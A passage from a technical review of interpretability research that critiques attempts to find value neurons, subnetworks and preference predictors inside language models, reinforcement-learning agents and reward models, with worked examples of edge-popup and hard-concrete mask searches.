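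The curve also doesn't show whether the information is concentrated in the value neurons or whether they are just one of many sets of units that carry enough of it. Xu and colleagues argue that a few units could be enough because the chance of success is a single number. But a network can spread a single number across every unit in a layer, as with the 100 weak units. A direct test would be to train new probes on random sets of units of the same size, and on all the units except the value neurons. If these probes do as well, the information is spread across the layer.

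### What happened when the value neurons were set to zero

Xu and colleagues also ablated the top 1% of value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by setting their activations to zero, one layer at a time. The model solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, before the ablation, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Units chosen by a next-token probe | Units chosen by Wanda |
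|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

For the next-token column, Xu and colleagues trained and pruned a probe in the same way, but to predict the next token instead of success. Wanda is an existing method for deciding which parts of a language model can be removed with little harm. In layer 5, removing the value neurons almost completely destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

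Such a collapse may have nothing to do with value, because a model that cannot write coherent sentences will fail at maths too. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masked top-ranked neurons one after another while tracking how well language models predicted text, and found that masking a handful of neurons can severely impair a model's language.

Xu and colleagues partly address this with a comparison on factual recall. When they zeroed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy fell by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K (school maths) and 16.0 on ARC (science questions). On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other, so the model could evidently still use language. But this test doesn't cover layer 5, where the collapse was nearly total.

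Length may also explain some of the difference. If the damage gave each token a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, a five-token answer would survive 99.5% of the time, but a 500-token solution only 61%. Long factual tasks, such as writing a biography, would be a better comparison because errors would accumulate in the same way.

Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence", which is more cautious than their abstract. They warn that probes trained on different sets of answers from the same model might select different units, and that the selected units might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The overlap matters because setting a large activation to zero disturbs the model more than setting a small one to zero, whatever the unit represents. They also tried four existing ways of choosing unusually large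 or influential parts of the model to disable. The most damaging lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, far less than disabling the value neurons did. They again made these comparisons only in layer 2.

A stricter control is to remove random parts whose activations are as large as those of the chosen parts. Fujisawa and Kondo used such a control on a language model tuned for maths in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to find features specific to the tuned model. The features recurred when they retrained the crosscoder from different random starting points, but removing them had no detectable effect specific to maths compared with the matched control. A repeatable search can therefore still find features that the network doesn't use for the task.

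### Overlap between datasets and models

If value neurons are a lasting part of a model, probes trained on different datasets should select the same ones. To check this, Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. For three datasets in the 14-billion-parameter model, the overlap was always above chance, and it often rose sharply when they kept only the top few units.

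They also compared a base model with two versions that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning. When they kept 1% of the units in each model, the base model's set had an overlap of 0.28 with one version's set and 0.29 with the other's, compared with 0.005 for random selections. An overlap of 0.28 means that two sets of 50 units share about 22, so more than half of each set differs. The overlap suggests that many of these units carried information about success before the reinforcement learning started.

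Units could also recur for less interesting reasons. A unit with unusually large activations is likely to have them on every dataset and in every model derived from the same base. The probes' starting weights could also contribute, since the paper lists a single random seed for training them. If all the probes started from the same weights, the same inputs would have been slightly favored each time. This effect is probably minor, because the next-token probe's selection overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. Running the search with several seeds would show whether the starting weights matter.

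### "Dopamine neurons" and the use of a predictor to guide answers

The second kind of unit in the study tracks changes in the chance of success. It is named after dopamine neurons, which respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs and had the model complete each answer several times from each break. If 3 of 10 completions are right before a paragraph and 8 of 10 are right after it, that paragraph's score is about +0.5. They trained a smaller probe to predict these scores from the average activations in each paragraph, using only paragraphs with scores above +0.3 or below -0.3, and pruned the probe as before.

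The correlation between predictions and scores barely changed with pruning, but it was weak. It averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order, and fell to 0.15 when the researchers included changes as small as 0.1. The clearest illustration is unit 1517 in layer 5. In the examples shown, it peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake. Zeroing 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers, much more than the 1% in the maths experiment, shifted these peaks and dips. Zeroing 20% of random units left them mostly in place.

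The probe was still useful for choosing between possible next steps. At each paragraph break the model wrote four candidates, and the probe picked one. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random pick and 67.3% for the best alternative, in which the model judged its own candidates. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%. This is close to the use that Wichers proposed, since a predictor taken from a network guided that network's behaviour. But the predictor guided a search instead of serving as a reward for further training, and its target was a correct answer, not a human preference.

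### The same procedure with human preference labels

Xu and colleagues had a reward for every answer and did not test tasks where such a signal is hard to get, such as open-ended writing. Human preference labels are scarcer. On a layer with 5,000 units, their value probe would have more than 5 million weights, while Wichers's predictors learned from 50 labels. With so few labels, a linear probe with an L1 penalty is a better starting point. The rest of the procedure carries over with some changes:

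1. Freeze the agent and record the activations of each layer separately. Label the states by whether the human is satisfied, not by the agent's reward. Keep whole episodes together when dividing the states into sets for training, choosing settings and final testing.
2. Put every unit on the same scale, using averages and standard deviations from the training set, so that the size of a weight reflects the unit's usefulness more than its units of measurement.
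3. If each state has its own label, train the probe to predict that label. Use temporal differences only if the human gives a single verdict at the end. The probe then estimates how satisfied the human will eventually be if the agent carries on as it does now, so it may need retraining whenever the agent's behaviour changes.
4. Prune to smaller and smaller sets of units, retrain the probe at each size, and plot the AUC on states that played no part in the selection. Include the best single unit, a probe on the raw observations and an obvious shortcut, such as the number of apples taken.
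5. At each size, train other probes on random sets of units and on everything outside the selected set. If they do equally well, the search has found a predictor but has not located it in a small part of the network.
6. Repeat the search with new random seeds and resampled episodes. Count how often each unit appears, and treat closely correlated units as a group, since the choice between them is mostly chance.
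7. Ablate the selected units and, for comparison, random units with equally large activations. In the apple game, the agent should get worse at timing the fence but should still be able to find the apple button.

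## Searching among weights

One unit can mix several signals. Suppose a unit in the apple game becomes active both when the human is close to anger and when a storm is coming, because either can make the agent lose apples. A mask over units has to keep both signals or drop both, but a mask over weights can remove only the weight that carries the storm signal into the unit, leaving the anger signal by itself.

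The invented garden agent shows how such a mask can turn an agent into a preference predictor. Its score for picking is B − A, where unit A is above zero exactly when the owner is annoyed. This score does not reliably show whether she is annoyed. It is 1 when the agent has taken three apples while she is watching, which annoys her, and also 1 when it has taken four while she wasn't watching, which doesn't. The mask sets the weight from B to zero and leaves every other weight unchanged, so the score becomes −A, which is below zero exactly when she is annoyed.

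Nobody can try every mask in a real agent. A layer of 1,000 weights has about $10^{299}$ subnetworks that keep half the weights. The researcher therefore needs a way to start from a bad mask and use the labelled states to improve it in small steps.

### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, introduced an algorithm for this called edge-popup. They used it to find accurate subnetworks in networks that nobody had trained, but the same steps work on a trained agent:

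1. Freeze the weights and give each one a score. Choose a percentage $k$ of weights to keep.
2. In each layer, keep the $k$% of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Run some labelled states through the masked network and measure its error in predicting whether the human is satisfied.
4. Use the error to adjust the scores of all the weights, including those set to zero, and go back to step 2.

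An agent's network outputs scores for actions, so the researcher also has to reuse one of these outputs to predict preferences or add a new one.

Write $w_{uv}$ for the weight from unit $u$ to unit $v$, $Z_u$ for the activation of $u$, and $s_{uv}$ for the weight's score. The input to unit $v$ is

$$I_v = \sum_u w_{uv}\, Z_u\, h(s_{uv})$$

where $h(s_{uv})$ is 1 if the score is in the top $k$% of its layer and 0 otherwise.

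Step 4 is the difficult one. Training normally works out how a tiny change in each number would change the loss and moves the number accordingly. A tiny change in a score almost never changes which weights make the cut, so it almost never changes the loss. Edge-popup avoids this problem with the straight-through gradient. It uses the real mask to compute the prediction, but when it works backwards from the error it treats $h(s)$ as if it were simply $s$. With a step size of $\alpha$, this gives the update

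$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u$$

The term $\partial L/\partial I_v$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's input. If it is negative, a higher input would reduce the loss, so scores rise for weights that push the input up and fall for weights that push it down. A removed weight still has a value and receives an activation, so its score can rise until it returns to the subnetwork.

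Suppose a layer has only four weights, all feeding into a single unit. Let $k$ be 50%, $\alpha$ be 0.1 and $\partial L/\partial I$ be −1.

| Weight $w$ | Activation $Z$ | Contribution $wZ$ | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 (kept) | 0.95 (kept) |
| −0.4 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.6 (kept) | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.53 (kept) |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

Before the update, the mask keeps the weights 0.5 and −0.4, and the unit's input is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. After the update, the weight 0.3 ranks slightly above −0.4 and replaces it, so the input rises to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, as needed to reduce the loss.

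Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap always lowers the loss on the current batch of examples, provided the loss is smooth enough. One weight can overtake another only if its score rises by more, and each score rises by $-\alpha\,(\partial L/\partial I)\,wZ$. The new weight's contribution to the input must therefore differ from the old one's in the direction that reduces the loss. The estimated change in loss is $\partial L/\partial I$ times the change in input, which is −1 × 1.1 = −1.1 here. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input, which may not hold for a change as large as 1.1. The theorem also covers only the examples in the batch, so the loss could still rise in other states.

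The best pair in the example is 0.5 and 0.8, which would give an input of 0.9. The score of the weight 0.8 rises by 0.04 per step, and the score of the weight 0.3 rises by 0.03. If the activations and the gradient stayed the same, 0.8 would overtake 0.3 only on the 31st step, because its score started lower. The starting scores can therefore matter a lot when training is short.

The researcher also has to choose $k$. In random networks, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy with $k$ between 30% and 70%. They point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest near 50%, and that a random network with nearly all its weights gives random outputs. The second reason does not apply to a trained agent, since keeping all its weights gives back the agent. But even an accurate subnetwork with 90% of the agent's weights would hardly narrow down where the prediction comes from.

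Using the same $k$ in every layer is a simplification, because one layer may matter more to the prediction than another. *Can We Find Strong Lottery Tickets in Generative Models?* (2022) tried ranking the weights of all layers together instead. On a fully trained image generator, this gave slightly better images at three of four settings. Scores ranged from about 11 to 15, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.8 points, so the simplification did little harm there.

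### Masks that settle their own size

Fixing $k$ is awkward because nobody knows in advance how much of an agent deals with human preferences. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a search that also determines the size of the subnetwork. They looked for subnetworks of BERT, an early language model, that could do tasks such as labelling parts of speech.

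Their method multiplies each weight by a mask value $Z_i$ between 0 and 1 (a different quantity from the activation $Z_u$ above). A trainable number $\theta_i$ controls how high $Z_i$ tends to be. At each training step, the method draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{U_i}{1-U_i} + \theta_i\right)\right), \qquad Z_i = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,S_i - 0.1)\big)$$

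where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the values bunch towards the two ends. $S_i$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so $Z_i$ has a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\theta_i = 0$, it is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in another 17%, and somewhere in between in the rest. With $\theta_i = 6$, it is 1 in about 99% of draws. This is called a hard-concrete mask. Between the two ends $Z_i$ changes smoothly with $\theta_i$, so ordinary gradient descent can train it without the straight-through trick.

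Left alone, the search would have little reason to remove anything. Cao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the probability that each mask value is above zero. For $d$ mask values they minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma\!\left(\theta_i - \beta \ln\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

The sum divided by $d$ is the expected share of the mask that is still in use. $\lambda$ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then remains constant. This gives the search time to find useful weights before $\lambda$ starts pushing it to discard any.

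The subnetwork can take up more of some layers than others, so it also shows which layers the task relies on most. In BERT, the surviving weights for identifying parts of speech were in lower layers than those for recognising names, and the weights for grammatical relations between words were in between. The same method could locate an agent's preference predictor.

This method requires the researcher to set $\lambda$ instead of $k$, which is also awkward. It is noisier than edge-popup, too. Ramanujan and colleagues criticised an earlier method for drawing its masks at random, because the search would probably never sample the same subnetwork twice and the gradient estimates would become unstable. Hard-concrete masks are also random during training, so the same criticism should apply.

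### Weights, units or whole layers

One mask value can cover a group of weights instead of a single one. Cao and colleagues masked 72 matrices in BERT, each with 768 rows and 768 columns, at several levels of detail. Three of these were:

| Each mask value covers | Number of mask values |
|---|---|
| A whole matrix | 72 |
| One unit's weights in a matrix | 55,296 |
| A single weight | 42,467,328 |

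Masking single weights gives the finest control and can separate signals mixed within one unit. But 50 states with yes-or-no labels are too few to determine millions of mask values, so a great many masks will fit the labels by chance. Coarser masks reduce this risk and are easier to interpret, but they keep or drop mixed signals together. Cao and colleagues masked units in most of their experiments. Their subnetworks identified parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a probe with one hidden layer. They also ran the search on networks with reset weights to check how much the search could learn by itself.

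Even whole-matrix masks, which involve only 72 yes-or-no choices, did well on two of the three tasks. However, every search also trained an output layer on top of the masked network, which the count of 72 leaves out. A preference predictor built on BERT would need 769 numbers for a single linear output, which is usually enough to fit 50 labels without any mask. Anyone who runs this search on an agent should therefore also train the output layer on the unmasked agent and report how well that does.

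### Mask searches in trained networks

A subnetwork can be much better at a task than the network that contains it. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the shelf" described only the direct object, as in "she broke the cup on the shelf". When such a phrase described the indirect object, the network translated 47.0% of sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka then trained a mask of Cao's kind on some of these sentences, and the resulting subnetwork translated 91.4% of the others correctly. For phrases that described the subject, accuracy rose from zero to 57.0%, although the result varied widely across three runs.

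An agent might similarly contain a better estimate of what people want than its actions show. But when Kumon and Yanaka erased information about sentence structure from the subnetwork, they found that it depended only partly on that information. It had also learned a way to get the right answers without following the grammar. They had 30,000 new sentences to split between training and testing the mask, far more than the few dozen labels Wichers had in mind.

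With few labels, it may be better not to train the mask. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of language models that produce a given persona, such as an introvert. They scored each weight by its size times the average size of the activation it receives on examples of the persona, and kept the highest-scoring weights leading into each unit. Wanda, the pruning method that Xu and colleagues compared with their value neurons, uses the same score.

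This score measures how much a weight contributes, but not whether its contribution improves the prediction. In the worked example above, the four weights would score 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, so the mask would keep −0.4, which edge-popup removed.

Ye and colleagues also tried a version that compares two opposite personas and favours weights whose incoming activations differ most between them. This version would suit a search for preferences, which could compare satisfying states with unsatisfying ones. On a test of power-seeking answers, the best mask for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored 56.5%, compared with 41.0% for describing the persona in the prompt and 64.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

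The masks for opposite personality types differed in only about 1% of their entries on average. Both types therefore need most of the same weights, presumably to produce language at all. Much of a preference predictor would probably likewise consist of weights that let the agent see the human. Comparing its mask with one trained on an unrelated label, such as the position of a button, would help to separate those weights from the ones specific to preferences.

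*Persona-Pruner* (2026) does train its masks, using top-scoring selection and the straight-through gradient as in edge-popup, but it masks hidden units instead of single weights. This is mainly because removing whole units makes a model smaller on ordinary hardware, whereas scattered zeros need special software. Both studies targeted how a model talks, which is different from whether a person is satisfied.

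### The AI Safety Camp study

The direct test of a weight search on human preferences is *Extraction of human preferences*, which Nevan Wichers, Riccardo Volpato, Mislav Jurić and Arun Raja posted on 24 August 2021. Their project was part of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research ideas. They wanted to know whether human preferences are present in the hidden states of an agent trained around a human, and compared four ways of building a predictor:

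- **Agent fine-tuning.** The team took part of the agent's network, added new layers on top and trained the result on the labels. The name suggests that the agent's own weights changed as well, but the description leaves this open.
- **Observations only.** They trained a convolutional network, a standard type for images, on what the agent sees. This was the baseline.
- **Reduced activations.** They compressed the agent's activations into fewer numbers and trained a predictor on those.
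- **Subnetwork search.** They applied edge-popup to the trained agent to find weights useful for predicting the preference.

They began with the apple game from 2020 but described it differently. Wichers had the agent turn on the electric fence. In the 2021 post, the human turns it on after the agent has taken too many apples, and the agent loses reward. This could be a slip in the description or a real change to the game. If the game did change, the agent only had to stop collecting apples soon enough, and no longer had to time the fence by judging when the human was about to get angry.

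The other game used VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left, move right or fire. The scene also contained an infected marine and a simulated human, which appeared as a monster. The label indicated whether the simulated human was attacking the agent or the marine. This is quite different from a preference in the everyday sense, and the description of the game does not explain how knowing the target would help the agent earn reward.

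In both games the team trained each predictor on 50 labelled states, evaluated it on 500 and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the AUCs, with a dash where there is no result:

| Technique | Apple game | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Observations only (baseline) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reduced activations | 0.82 | – |
| Subnetwork search | 0.73 (75% of the network kept) | 0.75 (50% kept) |

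Agent fine-tuning beat the baseline in the apple game by only 0.02 AUC. A single test on 500 states, half of them satisfying, has a standard error of about 0.014 at this AUC, and the choice of 50 training states adds more variation. Averaging ten runs reduces this noise, but the post does not include the variation between runs, so it is hard to know whether the advantage is real.

In Doom, no method that used the agent's network beat the baseline. The subnetwork search came last in both games. It also kept at least half of the network, so even if it had predicted preferences well, it would not have narrowed the predictor down to a small part.

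The team concluded that their experiments showed no significant improvement over the 2020 study, and stopped. Two of them had been setting up a third test in the strategy game StarCraft II, but training an agent there was unstable and needed a lot of computing power, and they dropped it after the Doom results.

### Why the searches may have failed

Nobody has established why the results were so weak, so the explanations here are conjecture. These explanations differ for the two games and for the subnetwork search.

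In the apple game, the baseline rose from 0.80 in 2020 to 0.89, while the best predictor built on the agent's network fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91. The team may have tuned their image network more carefully, or the human's state may have been easier to see in their version of the game. Either would fit the suspicion that "too many apples" is a preference easy enough to predict without the agent's network.

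The Doom agent may never have learned whom the monster was attacking, because an agent can dodge and shoot quite well by reacting to whatever is close. The 2021 results also include no counterpart to the no-penalty agent from 2020. Comparing two Doom agents, one rewarded for protecting the marine and one not, would have shown whether the reward made a difference.

In the apple game, the agent's network predicted human preferences with an AUC of 0.91 after fine-tuning, but the subnetwork search, which only masked weights, reached 0.73. Unless fine-tuning changed the agent's own weights a great deal, the network already contained the information needed for better predictions and the search failed to find it.

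The starting scores are one possible reason. Ramanujan and colleagues started theirs at random, which does no harm in a network whose weights are also random. In a trained agent, random scores with $k$ at 75% would delete a random quarter of the weights in every layer before the search began. A path through three layers would survive with a probability of 0.42 ($0.75^3$), or 0.125 with $k$ at 50%. The search would first have to repair this damage to the agent.

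Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu ran into this problem in *Ex uno plures* (2021) when they used edge-popup on trained image classifiers. They found it "critical" to start each score in proportion to the size of its weight, which they did by dividing that size by the largest in the layer. In the worked example this gives starting scores of 0.625, 0.5, 0.375 and 1, so the first mask already keeps the weights 0.5 and 0.8, the best pair. That is partly luck, but large weights in a trained network are more likely to matter than small ones. If the experiment in the post used the random starting scores of Ramanujan and colleagues, which is unclear, that could explain much of its poor result.

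Zhang and colleagues also found that masking the final layer can seriously harm a subnetwork, so they left that layer whole. Their evidence is limited because they retrained the surviving weights after choosing the mask. After retraining, subnetworks averaged 72.3% on a set of images in 100 classes with carefully chosen masks and 71.4% with random ones, so the choice of weights hardly mattered once the weights could change. A search for something already in the agent has to keep the weights frozen, so a good start matters more.

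The search may also have been too short. In Doom, the team trained for at most 100 passes through 50 states in batches of 32, which is two updates per pass and at most 200 in all. Ramanujan and colleagues also made 100 passes when they searched for subnetworks that could classify small images, but they used 50,000 images in batches of 128, which is about 39,000 updates. In the worked example, a useful weight with a low starting score needed 31 updates to displace one slightly worse weight, even though every update pushed in the same direction. The team did tune their settings, and a large step size could have made up for some of the difference.

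The search may also work less well in small networks, which have fewer subnetworks to choose from. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) tested edge-popup on small random networks with simple artificial data, and its average accuracy was always noticeably below that of ordinary training. This result may not apply to a trained agent, whose weights are a better starting point than random ones.

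A researcher could test the search itself on a network that certainly contains the information being sought. They could train an agent with an extra output that reports the human's mood, delete that output, and run the search on the frozen network with 50 labels. The deleted output's accuracy would show how well the information could be read. If the mask still scored 0.73, the search would be at fault. If it scored well, the researcher could then run the same search on an agent trained without the extra output.

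## Searching models trained on human feedback

When a search of an agent's network finds nothing that predicts a human preference, the search may have missed it, or the agent may never have learned the preference. Reward models avoid this ambiguity because their developers train them to predict human judgements. A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that gives an answer a single score instead of predicting the next token. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, using the same Bradley-Terry rule that Christiano and colleagues applied to video clips. A search of a reward model therefore only has to find which parts of the network produce the score.

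A successful search of a reward model is evidence that the search method works, but it doesn't support Wichers's idea that agents learn preferences while pursuing another goal, because a reward model is trained only to predict human preferences.

Language models tuned on human feedback are less certain to contain a part that predicts human preferences. The tuning pushes a model towards answers that people prefer, either through a reward model's scores or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on people's comparisons of answers. A model could learn to write such answers without any part of it estimating how much people will like them.

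DPO does produce a predictor of sorts. It treats the change in an answer's log-probability as the answer's score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln p_{\text{tuned}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{base}}(y)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that the developers choose. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that tuning raised the log-probability of one answer by 6 and lowered that of another by 4. The scores are 0.6 and −0.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is 0.73, as for the two clips with totals of 2 and 1. But this calculation needs the whole tuned network and the whole base network (the model before tuning). It doesn't tell us whether a small part of the tuned network holds a similar estimate.

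### Units for helpfulness and harmlessness

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) describes the most thorough search of reward models so far. Tanwar and Atanasova used a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, one part judging how helpful answers are and the other how harmless. They started from six small language models, including the largest SmolLM2 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. From each they trained one reward model on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 54 reward models.

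The models trained on a single objective agreed with the human choice in 69–75% of held-out pairs, and the mixed models in 64–73%. When a dangerous request called for a refusal, the helpfulness models preferred the refusal in only 0.2% of test pairs. When a harmless question sounded alarming, the harmlessness models preferred the proper answer in only 6% of pairs. The helpfulness and harmlessness models therefore seem to differ largely in whether they favour answering or refusing.

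To find the units behind each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged every hidden unit's activation over the relevant comparisons and selected the top 10%. They then set these units to zero and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Reward model trained on | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −12 | +1 |
| Helpfulness | +5 | −7 |
| Both | −13 | −6 |

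Zeroing random units, or the units whose activations differed most from the base model's, did less harm. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the selected units support their own objective and often suppress the other one.

General damage could explain most of the same pattern. On pairs that call for refusing an offensive request, the harmlessness models' accuracy fell from 99% to 72%. On the alarming but harmless questions, it rose from 6% to 33%. Both figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, and so did nearly all the other results on paired answers. Adding random noise to a model's scores would also lower its accuracy where it does well and raise it where it does worse than chance. The reward scores also bunched around zero after the ablation, as they would if the units had simply carried a lot of the signal.

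The ranking also does not use information about which answer people preferred, so a unit that is equally active on preferred and rejected answers can reach the top 10%. Ranking units by the difference between their activations on preferred and rejected answers would avoid this. Random units with equally large activations would be a better control for the ablation.

### Units that both objectives share

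Tanwar and Atanasova then compared the units selected in the helpfulness and harmlessness models. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, on the measure that Xu and colleagues used for their value neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova report that the shared units make up under 5% of all units, but two sets that each contain 10% of all units would share about 6.7% at this overlap.

Random sets with the same number of units in each layer overlapped by 30%, whereas two random sets of 10% of the units, spread evenly over the layers, would overlap by only about 5%. The selected units must therefore be concentrated in certain layers, presumably those with large activations. The gap between 30% and 50% is evidence of sharing beyond the choice of layers, but some units may appear in both sets simply because they were already very active in the shared base model. Running the ranking on the base model would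 show how many of the shared units already ranked highly there.

In the mixed model, zeroing the shared units lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the units selected only for harmlessness lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively, and zeroing those selected only for helpfulness lowered it by 0 and 0.8. Part of this difference is due to size, since an overlap of 50% makes the shared set twice as large as either of the others. Still, the units selected only for harmlessness affected helpfulness tasks almost as much as harmlessness tasks, so the search did not isolate a part that handles only harmlessness.

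The last experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another and measures what changes. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared units' activations from the helpfulness model into the mixed model, with both given the same text, and separately did the same from the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

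| Units patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random units for comparison | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Selected for one objective only | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Random units for comparison | 0.00 | 0.02 |

An average of −0.50 would result if the patches disagreed in three-quarters of cases and agreed in the rest. So on harmlessness tasks, the same units usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which model their activations came from. There was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tasks.

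This result is better evidence than the ablations, because general damage would tend to move accuracy in the same direction both times, as the random units did on harmlessness tasks. It suggests that looking for one "preference unit" may be the wrong approach even in a reward model. A unit can strongly affect the score while its activation means different things in two models trained on different judgements. Anyone who uses such a unit as a predictor therefore has to take it from the network where they tested it.

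### A reward model built from sparse features

Instead of searching a finished reward model, a researcher can build one whose parts are easier to read. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a design they call SARM. They cut a language model in half and placed the encoder of a sparse autoencoder on top of the lower half. The encoder turns the activations at the end of an answer into feature strengths $z_i$, and the reward is their weighted sum:

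$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The larger version, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them can be active at once. Each active feature contributes $w_i z_i$ to the score, so anyone can list which features raised or lowered the score of a given answer.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on ordinary text, using only the activations at the last token of each sentence. They then froze the encoder and trained the weights $w_i$ and the layers below the encoder on 80,000 preference comparisons. The resulting readable model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, which was higher than the 71.8 scored by a conventional reward model based on a complete Llama model of the same family.

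The score was 68.4 when the encoder started from random weights instead of trained ones. The meaningful features therefore added about five points, but most of the performance did not depend on them. The layers below can evidently adapt to almost any encoder, and this adaptation could also have changed what the trained features respond to. SARM shows how to build a predictor out of sparse features, but it doesn't locate one that the language model already had.

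The researchers asked GPT-4o to describe each feature based on examples of text that activated it. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations and programming had positive weights, while features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones. These descriptions are loose. The examples for the ethics feature include the stock phrase "feel free to ask", and those for the offensive-language feature include a mild joke about sausages.

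To test whether they could control the score, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely tied to safe answers and multiplied its weight, $w_i$, by a constant. The scores of preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Part of this follows from the arithmetic, since changing $w_i$ cannot affect an answer's score unless the feature is active in that answer. The experiment also shows that the feature is rarely active elsewhere. The most important comparison would be with rejected answers to the same safety questions, because a feature that merely detects the topic would raise their scores too. The comparison group included these answers but mixed them with all the others, so a shift in their scores could be hard to see.

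### Reading feedback from a tuned language model

A language model tuned on feedback doesn't output a preference score, so researchers have to look for one in its activations. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. In their main experiment, they tuned three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). Because the reward for every word was known, they could check whether the tuned model had learned it.

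They chose the five layers whose weights had changed most during tuning and passed those layers' activations through sparse autoencoders. They then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The score for "great" was the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the score for "awful" was the negative of its distance from "okay". They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations. If the model had learned the reward, words with higher ratings should have had higher predicted scores.

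| Tuned model | Kendall correlation with the ratings | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76% | 84% |

A Kendall correlation compares the order of words in pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Of the three correlations, only this one was statistically significant. The probe for GPT-Neo-125m scored "precious" at −0.81, although people had rated it 2.7.

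The probes' accuracy on signs looks much better than their correlations, and the two results are hard to reconcile. If positive and negative words were equally common, that accuracy would produce a Kendall correlation above 0.3, even with random ordering within each group. The words may have been very unbalanced, as Marks and colleagues say their training data was. They suggest that the correlations were low because the probe's task was too fine-grained or because the models had failed to learn the exact ratings. The probes did better on words that the tuned models used more often.

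In a simpler test, Marks and colleagues tuned four models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons, and separately on data that rewarded toxic answers. Probes classified texts as likely to earn positive or negative feedback with 99.8–100% accuracy. But Llama-3-8B, another language model, had graded the original texts, and the researchers used its grades to create the positive and negative versions. The probes had to tell a toxic version from an inoffensive one, which an untuned language model can probably do. The study's baseline was a regression with random weights, but a probe on the untuned model would have shown whether the tuning had added anything.

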